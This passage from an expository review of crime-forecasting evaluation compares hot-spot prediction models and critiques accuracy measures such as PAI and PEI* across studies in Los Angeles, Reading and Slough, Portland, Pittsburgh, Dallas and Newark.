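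Both sides placed 20 boxes of the same size, so the comparison avoids the unequal areas of the Camden and Islington study. But it is fair only for 20 boxes, because the analysts' choices give a single point instead of a curve. An analyst with good information about an active burglar might still beat the model over the first three boxes.

The analysts were also a fairly weak benchmark. When Mohler and colleagues ranked boxes by the number of crimes in the past seven days, the top boxes captured 2.9% of crimes in Southwest, compared with the analyst's 2.1%. In the two Kent divisions, this method did slightly worse than the analyst, and none of the three differences was significant. The model estimated its background rates from a full year of data. In Southwest, 97% of its boxes were in the same place the next day and 62% were still there after 30 days, compared with 27% and 3% of the analyst's.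 Much of the model's advantage may have come from staying on chronic hot spots while the analysts followed last week's crimes. A map of crime counts over the same 365 days would have tested this, but the trial's accuracy tables include only three-day and seven-day maps.

### The effect of patrols

In three Los Angeles divisions, the team also tested whether the forecasts helped reduce crime. Each day, officers received either the model's boxes or the analyst's, chosen at random. The maps looked the same, and officers did not know there were two kinds. They could choose their own tactics and spent whatever time they had available in the boxes. The trial covered 510 days between November 2011 and January 2013.

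The analysis relates each division's daily number of crimes to the minutes officers spent in the boxes. On days with the model's boxes, 1,000 extra minutes of patrol were associated with 0.98 fewer crimes (standard error 0.43). On days with the analyst's boxes, they were associated with 0.47 fewer crimes (standard error 0.51). At average patrol levels, the estimate for the model's boxes amounts to 4.3 fewer crimes per division per week, or 7.4% fewer than with no patrol in the boxes. The standard error implies a 95% interval of roughly 1% to 14% for this reduction.

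Mohler and colleagues stress that only the model's effect was statistically significant, but that does not show that the model's boxes worked better than the analyst's. The two estimates differ by 0.51 crimes per 1,000 minutes, with a standard error of about 0.67, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

Both estimates may also misstate the effect of patrol, because the random draw decided whose boxes officers received but not how long they stayed there. Officers have less spare time on days with many emergency calls, and those may also be days with more crime. This would make patrol time look effective even if it did nothing. The bias should be similar for both kinds of box, so the comparison between them is more trustworthy than the 7.4%, but it is inconclusive.

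### Four products in Reading and Slough

London's Metropolitan Police ran a trial that compared algorithms with each other rather than with analysts. By late 2014 the force was using three commercial products in two boroughs each and a model built by its own analysts in the other 26. *Evaluation of the MPS Predictive Policing Trial* (Bryant, Azhar and colleagues, 2015), a report for the police by academics at Canterbury Christ Church University, assessed all four. The report doesn't name the companies because of non-disclosure agreements, so its results can't be tied to PredPol or to the self-exciting model.

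The in-house model was simple enough to work out by hand. It gave each crime from the last 21 days a weight of 3, 2 or 1, depending on the week it happened. It also gave weights of 3, 2 and 1 to zones reaching 50, 125 and 250 metres from each crime. The model then added up the weights in each 250-metre square and highlighted the ten or twenty squares with the highest totals.

Police were already using the forecasts in London, so Bryant and colleagues tested accuracy in Reading and Slough, two towns to the west. From January to April 2015, each product forecast four types of crime for every eight-hour shift. The flagged area was limited to 0.3125 square kilometres per town, about 0.8% of Reading and 1.0% of Slough. The evaluators allowed small overruns and accounted for them in PAI. Within the limit, the number and size of boxes could vary by product, and ranged from five boxes about 250 metres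 wide to 14 about 150 metres wide.

| Town | Crimes in the trial | Capture share, lowest to highest product | PAI, lowest to highest product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | 293 | 8.7% to 17.7% | 11.3 to 23.0 |
| Slough | 455 | 4.0% to 10.1% | 4.8 to 10.5 |

In Reading, the only significant difference was between the best and the worst product. In Slough, two products did better than the other two, but the PAI values did not clearly support this, and the significant differences were not consistent between the towns. The type of crime mattered more than the choice of product. In Reading, the products captured 13% to 54% of thefts from the person but at most 5% of burglaries. The evaluators looked closely at one product and found that a large proportion of its successful forecasts of theft from the person were in the main shopping area, which would also have stood out on any map of past thefts.

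Victims often don't know when a crime happened, which made it hard to assign crimes to short shifts. Only 45% of the burglaries and 36% of the thefts from vehicles had a reported time range that fell within one shift. The evaluators first assigned each crime to the midpoint of its range, as Mohler and colleagues had done for the Los Angeles burglaries. They then divided each crime among the shifts in proportion to how much of its time range fell in each. This changed the results only slightly, raising those in Reading to between 9.4% and 18.5%.

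Bryant and colleagues call their results illustrative and say that considerable doubts remain about the accuracy test, which was short and had missing and late data. A test this small could easily miss a real difference between products. Still, it gave the police little reason to buy a product, and the evaluators warn that small gains in accuracy may not justify the cost. They also cite an analysis of patrols in three London boroughs that found a slight fall in crime, too small to distinguish from chance.

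### The self-exciting model on other data

Adepeju and colleagues, who had no declared interest in any product, included the self-exciting model in their tests on Camden and Chicago's South Side. It had the highest average capture share for all six combinations of place and crime type when 20% of the area was flagged:

| Place and crime type | Self-exciting model | Best of three other methods |
|---|---|---|
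| Camden, shoplifting | 91.5% | 85.1% |
| Camden, violence | 59.7% | 52.2% |
| Camden, burglary | 47.4% | 38.8% |
| South Side, burglary | 51.5% | 48.8% |
| South Side, assault | 42.2% | 39.7% |
| South Side, vehicle theft | 39.8% | 39.1% |

The margins are moderate in Camden and small in Chicago. For vehicle theft, the fitting procedure found no triggering, so the "self-exciting" forecast was a fixed map of about seven months of thefts that did not change during 100 days of testing. It still slightly outperformed the prospective map and a kernel density map, both of which the researchers updated daily but based on only about two months of data.

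Results elsewhere are mixed. *Efficient allocation of law enforcement resources using predictive police patrolling* (2018) reports that the model predicted significantly more crime than competing methods, including plain kernel density estimation, in a four-week test in part of Bogotá. A univariate version, which uses only past crimes of the type being forecast, ranked low in the Pittsburgh comparison described later. *Étude critique d’un système d’analyse prédictive* (2014), a student report from Grenoble, examined Mohler's later model of homicide and gun crime in Chicago. A basic ranking of regularly updated hot spots did about as well as that model, measured by partial area under the curve.

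David Marsan, the French seismologist whose work on aftershocks inspired the fitting procedure, also questioned whether such models could do better than simple hot-spot maps. In *Values and Consequences in Predictive Machine Evaluation*, Benbouzid describes asking Marsan to run his own algorithm on Chicago crime data. In Marsan's best model, triggering accounted for only 1.7% of events. He also found that burglaries followed a different pattern in 2015 than in 2014, which makes forecasting from past data harder.

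Mohler replied that Marsan's model, with over 30 parameters, might be fitting noise. But he agreed that a simpler model could sometimes be better, and said that the triggered share had ranged from 0 to 0.5 across the cities and crime types his team had studied. Where the triggered share is close to zero, the self-exciting model ranks places by their background rates alone, and its curve is the same as that of a map of past crime.

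## Portland, 2017: how cell size and flagged area change the score

The tests described so far compared a few methods at a time, and some of the researchers chose their settings using the same crimes they scored. A contest in Portland, Oregon, avoided both problems. The National Institute of Justice, the research arm of the US Department of Justice, required entrants to submit forecasts by 28 February 2017 for periods that began the next day, so nobody could tune a model on the test data. With 62 algorithms, the contest was the largest known comparison of crime forecasts, according to Hunt (2018) in *NIJ’s Real-Time Crime Forecasting Challenge*.

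Entrants forecast calls to the police, not recorded crimes, and had almost a million past calls to work with. They forecast four categories of call. Burglary included calls about prowlers, and auto theft included calls about recovered vehicles. Street crime ranged from threats and disturbances to robberies and shootings. The fourth category, all calls for service, included the other three but left out some sensitive types, such as domestic violence and sexual offences. For each category, entrants could forecast periods of one week, two weeks, one month, two months and three months, all starting at the beginning of March. That made 20 forecasts, each with one prize for PAI and another for PEI*. Students, small teams and large businesses competed separately, so there were 120 prizes, worth $1.2 million in total.

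Entrants chose their cell size and how much area to flag, within limits set by the rules. They divided the police bureau's 147.71 square miles into equal cells of 62,500 to 360,000 square feet, the areas of squares 250 and 600 feet on a side. They then flagged between 0.25 and 0.75 square miles, or 0.17% to 0.51% of the city. An entrant could flag as few as 20 large cells or more than 300 small ones.

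The whole contest therefore covered only the first 0.5% of the horizontal axis, well below the 1% to 3% that Fitzpatrick and colleagues think a department can patrol. In an example from White and Hunt, a single police car patrols 0.25 square miles during a week.

### When one burglary is worth 29.5 points

Mohler and Porter entered as team PASDA and won nine of the 20 PAI prizes for large businesses. For each forecast, they prepared a random forest that used counts of past calls in each cell and a logistic regression in which the influence of a past call faded over time. The table below gives the better model's results for the shortest and longest periods, with about 0.25 square miles flagged. The last column is PAI divided by the number of calls captured, or the amount each captured call added to the score.

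| Category and period | Calls captured | Capture share | PAI | PAI per captured call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burglary, 1 week | 1 of 20 | 5.0% | 29.5 | 29.5 |
| Burglary, 3 months | 8 of 268 | 3.0% | 17.6 | 2.2 |
| Theft of autos, 1 week | 3 of 71 | 4.2% | 24.9 | 8.3 |
| Theft of autos, 3 months | 55 of 805 | 6.8% | 40.3 | 0.7 |
| Street crime, 1 week | 99 of 629 | 15.7% | 92.8 | 0.9 |
| Street crime, 3 months | 1,253 of 8,480 | 14.8% | 87.0 | 0.07 |
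| All calls, 1 week | 392 of 3,876 | 10.1% | 59.5 | 0.15 |
| All calls, 3 months | 5,570 of 55,744 | 10.0% | 58.8 | 0.01 |

For one week of burglary, the model captured 1 of 20 burglaries, or 5%. Dividing that by an area share of just under 0.17% gives a score of 29.5. The score would have been 0 if the model had missed that burglary and 59 if it had captured one more. For three months of street crime, a capture share of 14.8% for the same flagged area gives a score of 87.0, and capturing one call more or less would have changed it by only 0.07.

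Mohler and Porter chose which of two models to submit by testing both on data from spring 2016. In 2017, the model they chose did better in only nine of the 20 forecasts, about what chance would give. In the two-week burglary forecast, the submitted model captured one of 41 burglaries, while the other captured two. The choice mattered much less for street crime and all calls, where the two models' scores never differed by more than 2.9 points.

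The National Institute of Justice's list of winners contains other signs that the short burglary forecasts could reveal little. Four students tied on both indices for one week and for two weeks, probably because none of them captured any burglaries. Among the small teams, eight entries tied for the best PEI* in the one-week forecast, but only Intuidex won the PAI prize. Every entry flagged at least 20 cells, enough for a perfect map to capture all 20 burglaries, so PEI* was the number captured divided by 20, and entries with the same number of hits tied. PAI also depends on the flagged area, so Intuidex must have won by flagging slightly less ground than the other seven.

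In *Crime forecasting*, the machine-learning team at the software company CodiLime calls its only hit that week "a matter of luck". The team also notes that with so few burglaries, a dishonest entrant could in theory have won by arranging one or two in the right places.

### Why entrants flagged as little as possible

On a concave trade-off curve, PAI falls as the flagged area grows, so a contest judged on PAI rewards entrants for flagging the smallest area the rules allow.

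The entry that captured 14.8% of street crime on the minimum area had a PAI of 87. Suppose the flagged area had been tripled to the maximum, and the extra half square mile had half as many calls per square mile as the original quarter square mile. The larger map would have captured twice as many calls, 29.6% of the total, but its PAI would have dropped to 58. A department with enough officers to cover the larger area would prefer that map, but the map would rank far behind in a contest judged on PAI.

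Conduent Public Safety Solutions' *Real Time Crime Forecasting Challenge* (2017) explains that flagging the minimum number of cells gives the best PAI, but the company flagged slightly more to leave a margin for mistakes. CodiLime's team found that many small hot spots maximised PAI, while a few large ones were best for PEI*. Since one map could not do both, the team tossed a coin for each of the 20 forecasts to decide which prize to aim for.

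*Scalable High-Resolution Forecasting of Sparse Spatiotemporal Events with Kernel Methods* (Flaxman, Chirico and colleagues, 2018) describes an exception, an entry that won the large-business PAI prize for one week of burglary with 0.725 square miles flagged, close to the maximum. At that size, each captured burglary added only 10.2 points to the score. The entry beat PASDA's, which scored about 29.4 by capturing one burglary on the minimum area, so the winner must have captured at least three of the week's 20 burglaries.

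Flaxman and colleagues tuned their maps for PEI*, and for rare crimes a large flagged area scores better on that index. They flagged about 320 small cells for the burglary forecast. The best possible choice of that many cells would have captured every burglary in the city, so PEI* equalled the capture share, which can only grow as more area is flagged. They also flagged close to the maximum area for the two-week and one-month burglary forecasts and the one-week and two-week auto theft forecasts. They flagged close to the minimum for all calls for service, where even a perfect map of that size would have missed most calls.

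### Small cells raise PAI but not PEI*

Hunt plotted the entries by their two scores. In every category and period, entries that used smaller cells or flagged less total area had higher PAI but not higher PEI*. Hunt was surprised that cell size made no difference to PEI*.

A small example suggests the reason. Three large cells, each divided into four quarters, had the following numbers of crimes:

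| Large cell | Crimes in its four quarters | Total |
|---|---|---|
| A | 6, 1, 1, 0 | 8 |
| B | 5, 1, 0, 0 | 6 |
| C | 4, 1, 1, 0 | 6 |

Suppose the police can cover one large cell or any four quarters, which is a third of the area either way. On the coarse grid, a forecast that picks A captures 8 of the 20 crimes, for a PAI of 1.2. No other large cell had more crimes, so the forecast's PEI* is 1. On the fine grid, a forecast that picks the quarters with 6, 5, 1 and 1 crimes captures 13, for a PAI of 1.95. The best four quarters had 16 crimes, so this forecast's PEI* is 0.81. The fine-grid forecast captures more crime on the same area but gets a lower PEI*, because it is compared with the best four quarters rather than the best large cell.

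For street crime in March 2017, Conduent Public Safety Solutions flagged 20 cells of the largest size, about 0.26 square miles in total. These cells had 282 calls, and the best 20 cells on the same grid had 300, so the company won the efficiency prize with a PEI* of 0.94. One of Mohler and Porter's models used cells of the smallest size and captured 405 of the month's 2,680 calls on slightly less ground, so the prize-winning map captured 30% fewer calls. The model's PAI was 89.1, while the contest's formula gives about 60 for Conduent's map. (The company's report gives a PAI of 7.4, which cannot be on the same scale.)

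PAI and PEI* are guaranteed to rank forecasts the same way only when the forecasts share a grid and flag equal areas. The March forecasts flagged almost equal areas, but the two scores still diverged because the hindsight maximum also depends on the grid. Entrants could choose both grid and area, and PAI and PEI* had different winners in 17 of the 20 large-business forecasts.

PEI* measures how well a forecast ranks the cells of its own grid. It can hide the number of calls captured, which is more useful for choosing between two maps that cover the same area. If the rules allowed one cell the size of the city, an entrant could get a PEI* of 1 with no skill.

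Small cells have drawbacks that neither index measures. The rules did not require flagged cells to touch, so officers would have to travel between up to 112 small cells instead of 20 large ones to cover the minimum area. Small cells are also harder to rank for rare crimes, because most have none. Conduent Public Safety Solutions chose the largest size after seeing that smaller cells often had no crimes or switched between high and low from month to month.

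Hunt suggests that PAI may need an adjustment that penalises small cells, as adjusted R-squared penalises statistical models with many variables. The comparison is inexact because extra variables can improve a model's fit to old data without improving its forecasts, whereas the small cells in Portland captured more of the calls made after the forecast. The cost of patrolling scattered cells would be a better reason for a penalty. Hunt also warns departments to keep the cell size constant when they evaluate a policing strategy over time. Switching to smaller cells halfway through can raise PAI even if nothing has changed on the street.

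### Rotated and floating grids

Entrants had little left to gain from better ranking in the largest category, all calls for service, and needed a better grid to raise their PAI much further. Flaxman and colleagues report that the best PEI* among all entrants in this category was nearly 0.9 for one week and levelled off at about 0.97 for longer periods.

Mohler and Porter fixed the cells at the smallest allowed area and used a program to choose their height, the angle of the grid and its starting position. For each trial grid, the program counted the past calls in every cell, fitted a forecasting model and calculated PAI on test data. It then adjusted the grid and tried again. PAI jumps whenever turning the grid moves a call into another cell, so they used a search method that needs only the scores, not their slopes. Their final grid for street crime had rectangular cells running from north-east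 to south-west.

The next table compares the PAI of their random forest on the two kinds of grid.

| Category | Fixed grid | Rotated grid | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Street crime | 78.75 | 84.99 | 8% |
| Burglary | 13.59 | 18.12 | 33% |
| Theft of autos | 32.57 | 34.90 | 7% |
| All calls | 59.12 | 61.26 | 4% |

The large gain for burglary may reflect only a few crimes, since the two scores are in a ratio of four to three, the same as capturing eight burglaries rather than six. The gains for the more common call types are based on more data. Mohler and Porter do not say which period the comparison covers. If it was the spring of 2016, when they tuned their grids, the figures are biased in favour of the rotated grid.

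A grid that follows the streets helps partly because of how locations were recorded. Flaxman and colleagues note that the contest data placed each call on the street in front of its address, and that many streets in central Portland run at an angle to north. A long, thin cell along such a street covers a row of calls, while a square aligned with north wastes much of its area inside blocks.

In their own entries, Flaxman and colleagues found that allowing rotation raised PEI* by only 0.029 on average and improved 10 of the 20 forecasts. This is consistent with the gains in PAI, because a grid that fits the streets better raises the hindsight maximum along with the number of calls captured, so much of the improvement cancels out in PEI*.

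After the contest, the PASDA team extended its approach with CrimeRank, an algorithm that scores many overlapping cells instead of using a single fixed grid. It flags the highest-scoring cell, then the next highest that does not overlap a flagged cell, and continues until it has used up the allowed area. In an illustration with 16 grid cells and four crimes, each crime falls in a different cell, so flagging two cells of the fixed grid captures at most two crimes, for a PAI of 4. If the crimes lie in close pairs on either side of cell boundaries, two freely placed cells of the same size can capture all four, for a PAI of 8.

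On three months of street crime in Portland, a version of CrimeRank with rotated, floating cells reached a PAI of 100, compared with 87 for PASDA's contest entry. These scores correspond to capturing about 17% and 14.8% of crime. The cells would have broken the contest rules, but that wouldn't matter to a police department. More importantly, the team already had the test data when it developed the method, so the 100 is weaker evidence than the 87.

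The forecasting in several winning entries was simple compared with the work on grids. CodiLime mainly assumed that places with many past crimes would have more. Conduent Public Safety Solutions left out the two most recent months of data and still won a prize. In the random forest for street crime, the most useful predictor was the number of street-crime calls in the cell 6 to 14 months before the forecast period. Calls from the last two months contributed about half as much.

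Flaxman and colleagues used a more elaborate model, which beat a standard kernel density map in 18 of the 20 forecasts and raised PEI* by 0.16 on average. The largest gains were for rare crimes over short periods, where the standard map often captured nothing. Most of the improvement came from choosing the settings carefully, since PEI* fell by just 0.05 when they removed the most complex part of the model and kept only well-tuned density maps of past calls.

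### Area or street length

Grids work better when they follow the streets, so area may not be the best measure for the horizontal axis. Officers travel along streets, and the land inside a city block adds no patrol work. Drawve and Wooditch (2019), in *A research note on the methodological and theoretical considerations for assessing crime*, argue that PAI should replace area with street length or the number of street segments (stretches of road between neighbouring junctions).

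The choice matters because streets are not evenly spread. Suppose a downtown district has 1% of a city's area, 2% of its street length and 10% of its crime. Its PAI is 10 by area and 5 by street length. If patrol time depends on street length, the area-based figure makes the district look like twice as good a use of officers as it is.

In *Predictive Crime Mapping*, Rosser, Davies and colleagues (2016) compared grid squares with street segments, using 5,862 residential burglaries in a large British city. They tested two versions of ProMap, which gives extra weight to recent and nearby burglaries. One version scored squares 150 metres wide and spread the risk from each burglary equally in all directions. The other scored street segments and spread the risk only along the road network, where it faded with distance and divided equally among the onward streets at each junction. A burglary therefore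 added nothing to the risk of a house just across a railway line unless a short enough route connected the two.

The researchers used 60 days of data to set the reach of each method, then tested daily forecasts on the next 90 days. To plot both methods on the same horizontal axis, they measured the total length of street inside the flagged squares, so 5% on that axis means 5% of the city's street length for both.

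With 5% of the street length flagged, the street-based forecast captured about 20% more burglaries than the grid. This is a relative gain, so if the grid captured 20% of burglaries, the street-based forecast would capture about 24%. At 10% of the street length, the average daily gain was 25%. The gain was statistically significant at most of the coverage levels tested. At 2%, the two methods did equally well on about a third of days. This is unsurprising, since the city has about 14 burglaries a day and such a small flagged area usually captures few of them.

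Between 40% and 50% of the top-ranked squares contained no part of a top-ranked street segment. Rosser and colleagues regard these squares as false detections, flagged only because they were a short straight-line distance from several burglaries. The grid also missed short risky streets because it averaged their risk with that of quieter streets in the same square.

The comparison changed both the route along which risk spreads and the size of the unit. A 150-metre square can contain several street segments, and the Portland results show that smaller units alone can raise the share of crime captured in a given area. A third curve for much smaller squares would have shown how much of the 20% came from following the streets. The test also assumed that officers would cover every street in a flagged square. Rosser and colleagues think officers are more likely to pick one or two. If so, the grid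 would require less patrolling than the test measured, but the patrols would also reach a smaller share of burglaries.

### What empty land does to the score

Measuring street length instead of area also removes most of the distortion from empty land, which doubled the PAI of the ten-cell city when it gained ten cells of woodland. If Portland annexed uninhabited land equal to its own area, the PAI of PASDA's street-crime entry would go from 87 to 174, with the same 1,253 calls captured in the same cells. The old curve would shrink into the left half of the graph, and the right half would be a flat line at 100%. PEI* would not change, because the number of crimes captured and the maximum that could have been captured would stay the same.

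If a tenth of Portland's study area were river, forest and runway with no calls, leaving it out would lower PASDA's PAI from 87 to about 78. The choice of study area didn't affect the contest ranking, because every entrant had the same 147.71 square miles.

Land without streets does not affect an axis that measures street length. The axis can still distort the score if it includes streets where the crime can hardly occur, such as a motorway or an industrial road in a forecast of home burglary. Counting only streets with homes would be fairer for burglary.

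Even if two studies treat empty land the same way, PAI values from different cities, such as Portland and London, can be hard to compare because the maximum PAI depends on the share of area flagged. The maximum is 1 divided by that share, reached when the flagged area contains all the crime. It is about 589 for the contest's minimum area but only 33 for Chainey and colleagues' London test, which flagged 3% of the area and had a PAI of 6.59 for street crime. Dividing each PAI by its maximum gives the share of crime captured, which is 15% for Portland's PAI of 87 and 20% for London's 6.59. A fair comparison would need both curves at the same area share.

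## Pittsburgh: ten forecasting models on one set of curves

Fitzpatrick, Gorr and Neill (2020) drew trade-off curves for ten models on one plot in the study behind a patrol programme in Pittsburgh, Pennsylvania. The most complex were neural networks, flexible models that pass their inputs through layers of weighted sums. The simplest was a 12-month moving average, which ranks each cell by its average crime count over the past year. The Los Angeles field trial did not compare the self-exciting model with a map of the past year's crime.

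The models forecast serious violent crime (homicide, rape, robbery and aggravated assault) one week ahead in cells 500 feet on a side. During the three-year test, the researchers kept refitting the models on the most recent two years of data. All ten models were tested on the same cells, weeks and crimes, so the comparison avoids both the unequal areas of the London study and the mixture of grids in Portland.

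The moving average had the highest curve from 0 to 3% of the city's area, the range that matters for patrols. The table gives the partial area under the curve (pAUC) up to 1% of the city's area.

| Model | Published pAUC | Relative to the moving average |
|---|---|---|
| 12-month moving average | 1.31 | 100% |
| Best neural networks | 1.23 | 94% |
| Univariate self-exciting model | 0.87 | 66% |

If both axes were shares, the area under the curve up to 1% of the city could not exceed 0.01, so the published figures must be on another scale and only their ratios are usable. Averaged over area shares up to 1%, the best networks captured about 6% fewer crimes than the moving average, and the self-exciting model captured a third fewer than the moving average.

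A gap of 6% could be partly luck, but even a tie would favor the moving average over the networks, because an analyst can calculate it in a spreadsheet and explain it to a patrol sergeant in one sentence.

The self-exciting model's result is harder to explain, since even without triggering, its background rates should rank places much as a long-run average does. It did a third worse, which suggests that the background rates were poor estimates or that the model gave recent crimes too much weight. The univariate version used only past serious violent crimes, and most cells have very few. The Los Angeles model beat even a 39-week map of burglaries, so the type of crime or the fitting method may matter a good deal.

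### How widely the flags spread

A department that followed the moving average would send officers to nearly the same cells every week. When a 12-month window moves forward by a week, 51 of its 52 weeks stay the same, so the ranking changes slowly. Fitzpatrick and colleagues measured how widely each model spread its flags with a quantity they call hot spot selection entropy. If pᵢ is the share of all flags that went to cell i over the whole test, then

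entropy = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Suppose a department flags two cells a week for four weeks, which makes eight flags. Three forecasts might distribute them as follows:

| Forecast | Flags per cell | Entropy | Equivalent number of cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same two cells every week | 4, 4 | 1 | 2 |
| One fixed cell and a new one each week | 4, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Two new cells every week | 1 each in eight cells | 3 | 8 |

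The last column is 2 to the power of the entropy, which is the number of cells that would give the same entropy if they shared the flags equally. In the forecast with one fixed cell, that cell has half the flags and contributes 0.5 × 1 to the entropy. The other four cells have an eighth each and together contribute 4 × 0.125 × 3, which gives an entropy of 2 bits.

Pittsburgh has about 55 square miles of land, or roughly 6,200 cells of this size. Flagging the same 1% of them every week would give an entropy of 6.0, and spreading the flags evenly over the whole city would give 12.6. Random flagging scores close to the maximum, so a high entropy alone does not show that a forecast is good.

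Entropy also does not depend on timing. A forecast that flags one cell for six months and another for the next six has the same entropy as one that switches between them every week, although only the weekly switching would keep moving officers around. Repeat rates, like those from the Los Angeles trial, measure this switching directly.

### A network for temporary hot spots

Most hot-spot programmes patrol chronic hot spots, which are easy to identify. Fitzpatrick and colleagues wanted to reach temporary ones too, for both effectiveness and equity. They trained another neural network to predict rises in a cell's crime above its own yearly average, instead of the amount of crime.

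Ranking cells by predicted rise instead of predicted level can reverse their order. Suppose cell A averages 0.20 violent crimes a week and its forecast for next week is 0.21, while cell B averages 0.02 and its forecast is 0.10. A moving average puts A first. The network trained on rises puts B first, because B's forecast is 0.08 above its average and A's is only 0.01 above. Yet A should have about twice as many crimes as B next week. A ranking by rises leaves out many of the places where most crime happens, so it captures a smaller share of crime than a ranking by level, even when its forecasts are correct.

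In return, the network spreads patrols much more widely. Its entropy was 10.53, equivalent to flagging about 1,480 cells equally often, or nearly a quarter of the city.

The researchers then drew a curve for a combined list of chronic and temporary hot spots. Combining them lowered the share of serious violent crimes captured by about 1.5 percentage points, or three in every 200 crimes. The curve can't show whether the change is worthwhile, because it measures the crimes that occur in flagged cells, not the crimes that patrols would prevent there. If a chronic list captured 12% of crime and a combined list 10.5%, patrols on the combined list would have to prevent a 14% larger share of the crimes in their cells to prevent as many crimes overall. The field trial in the next section measured prevention.

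### Past robberies against a random forest in Dallas

The Pittsburgh result covers only one city and one group of crimes, but a study of robbery in Dallas had a similar result for much longer forecasts. Wheeler knew that the Dallas police were interested in buying software for risk terrain modelling, which scores places by nearby features such as bars or subway entrances. Wheeler and Steenbeek (2020), in *Mapping the Risk Terrain for Crime Using Machine Learning*, tested this method against kernel density estimation, plain counts of past robberies and a random forest. They used cells 200 feet on a side, which makes more than 200,000 cells in a city the size of Dallas.

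The random forest did far better than risk terrain modelling and kernel density estimation, but only slightly better than counts of past robberies. Wheeler (2020), in *Recent Papers on Hot Spots of Crime in Dallas*, adds that the forest beat risk terrain modelling whatever share of the city was flagged, and that the counts also beat risk terrain modelling by a wide margin.

Risk terrain modelling did badly partly because it applies one rule to the whole city. If being within 800 feet of a subway entrance raises the risk score, it does so at every entrance, though most entrances are fairly safe and a few account for most of the robberies. With only two kinds of risky feature, each counted as near or not near, the model can give just four scores. A count of past robberies separates the dangerous entrances from the quiet ones without any theory of why they differ. Wheeler still sees a use for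 the method, because a list of nearby risk factors can suggest what to change at a hot spot.

The forest's small lead over past counts may come partly from how Wheeler and Steenbeek handled ties. They assumed the worst case, in which the tied cells with the fewest later crimes come first. If 100 cells are tied and ten of them will each have one robbery, flagging half at random would capture five robberies on average, but the worst-case rule captures none. This hurts a ranking by counts more than a random forest, because most small cells have had no robberies or only one, while a forest's scores take many more values. Some of the data on businesses and other features were also newer than the crimes, which could have helped the forest a little. Wheeler and Steenbeek doubt that this mattered much, since such places rarely move.

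They also trained a random forest using only each cell's map coordinates, and it still predicted future robberies very well. The model had no information about bars, poverty or anything else except where robberies had happened before, so it was in effect a more complicated way of mapping past crime.

### Eight models in Newark

A more recent comparison, *From Data to Action* (Tissandier and Gimenez-Santana, 2026), appears to contradict the Pittsburgh results. It tested eight models on crime in Newark, New Jersey, from 2020 to 2023, using monthly forecasts for cells 1,000 feet on a side, to see whether models simple enough for a community organiser to understand could match complex ones. The table gives its results for aggravated assault and homicide. PAI and capture share are for the 10% of cell-months (one cell in one month) that each model ranked highest. The last column is the area under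 the ROC curve.

| Model | How it scores a cell | PAI | Capture share | ROC area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explainable boosting machine | Adds up a fitted curve for each input, and for some pairs | 3.92 | 39% | 0.86 |
| XGBoost | Adds up hundreds of decision trees, each correcting earlier errors | 3.74 | 37% | 0.85 |
| Lasso | Regression limited to ten inputs | 3.27 | 33% | 0.84 |
| "KDE" model | Six-month average, smoothed nearby crime and a constant for each census tract | 3.17 | 32% | 0.80 |
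| SIRUS | Ten if-then rules | 3.07 | 31% | 0.82 |
| FasterRisk | A short scorecard with whole-number points | 3.06 | 31% | 0.82 |
| Risk terrain modelling | Nearby businesses and institutions | 2.84 | 28% | 0.77 |
| Moving average | Crime in the cell over the last six months | 1.90 | 19% | 0.64 |

The best model captured twice as much crime as the moving average, but other results in the paper suggest that this was an unusually weak baseline. One of the SIRUS rules splits the training data almost in half by the median age of residents. In the half with the lower median ages, only 0.4% of cell-months had an assault or homicide, compared with 18% in the other half. Many of the low-risk cells probably have few or no residents, as at the airport and the port, which would explain so large a difference better than age does. Some cells may even lie outside the city, because the data set's 39,456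 cell-months would fit a grid of 822 cells over 48 months, and the paper counts only 555 cells in Newark.

Picking cells at random from the higher-risk half would therefore find an assault or homicide about 18% of the time. The cells that the moving average ranked highest had one 17% of the time. Six months of assault records probably carry more information than that, especially since the same kind of average did well for vehicle theft, with an ROC area of 0.84 against 0.88 for the best model. Something probably went wrong with the assault baseline, so beating it proves little.

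The "KDE" model is a better stand-in for a map of past crime. Most of its improvement over the moving average probably came from the census-tract constants, which amount to a coarse map of each neighbourhood's long-run crime level. The kernel density score doesn't explain the improvement, because its coefficient was small and negative, so more crime nearby slightly lowered the forecast. The model captured 32% of crime, close to the lasso's 33% and seven percentage points behind the best model. The scorecard also reflects long-run differences between places, since its largest point values belong to two individual cells.

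The seven-point lead may also be overstated. Tissandier and Gimenez-Santana used 80% of the data for training and 20% for testing, but they do not say that they split it by date. Crimes occurred in almost the same share of cell-months in both parts, as a random split would produce. If the split was random, the models could use a place's later crimes to forecast its earlier ones, which could have helped the complex models more than the six-month average.

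An area share of 10% is also too large for patrols. Tissandier and Gimenez-Santana did not aim to direct patrols, and they chose to rank the models by ROC area. They warn of a "top-k trap", in which a model looks accurate because the researcher scores only its highest-ranked places. Those places are often the easiest to predict, and officials learn nothing new from a forecast that someone will be robbed in Times Square tonight.

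The warning is sound, but a model can also score well over the whole range through a different kind of easy prediction, recognising places where almost no assaults happen. Sorting the Newark training data into the two halves of the age rule, with no further ranking, would already give an ROC area of about 0.76, so this could account for most of the distance from chance to the best model's 0.86. The choice of measure also changes the order of the models. The "KDE" model is sixth by ROC area but fourth by crime captured in the top 10%.

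### Deep learning without a past-crime baseline

Albors Zumel, Tizzoni and Campedelli (2025), in *Deep Learning for Crime Forecasting*, tested a larger neural network in Baltimore, Chicago, Los Angeles and Philadelphia. It processes a sequence of maps, combining information from neighbouring cells with a memory of earlier time steps. It forecast crime 12 hours ahead in cells of 0.2 square kilometres, and its inputs included past crime, census data and counts of people's movements.

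The network had higher precision, recall and F1 scores than logistic regression, a random forest and a simpler neural network with a memory in all four cities. Precision is the share of flagged cells where a crime occurred, recall is the share of crime cells that the model flagged, and F1 combines the two. None of these measures holds the flagged area constant. The comparison is a reasonable test of whether the larger network's design helps, but it does not show that the network would beat a list of the cells with the most crime last year.

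The input sequences covered only the previous two or 14 days. The network did best with both movement and census data. Census data differ from cell to cell and change slowly, so they may have partly made up for the missing long-run crime record. With all the inputs, the 14-day sequence worked better for violent crime and the two-day sequence for property crime. The advantage of a longer history for violent crime fits the Pittsburgh result. A 12-month average would have been an informative fourth model for comparison.

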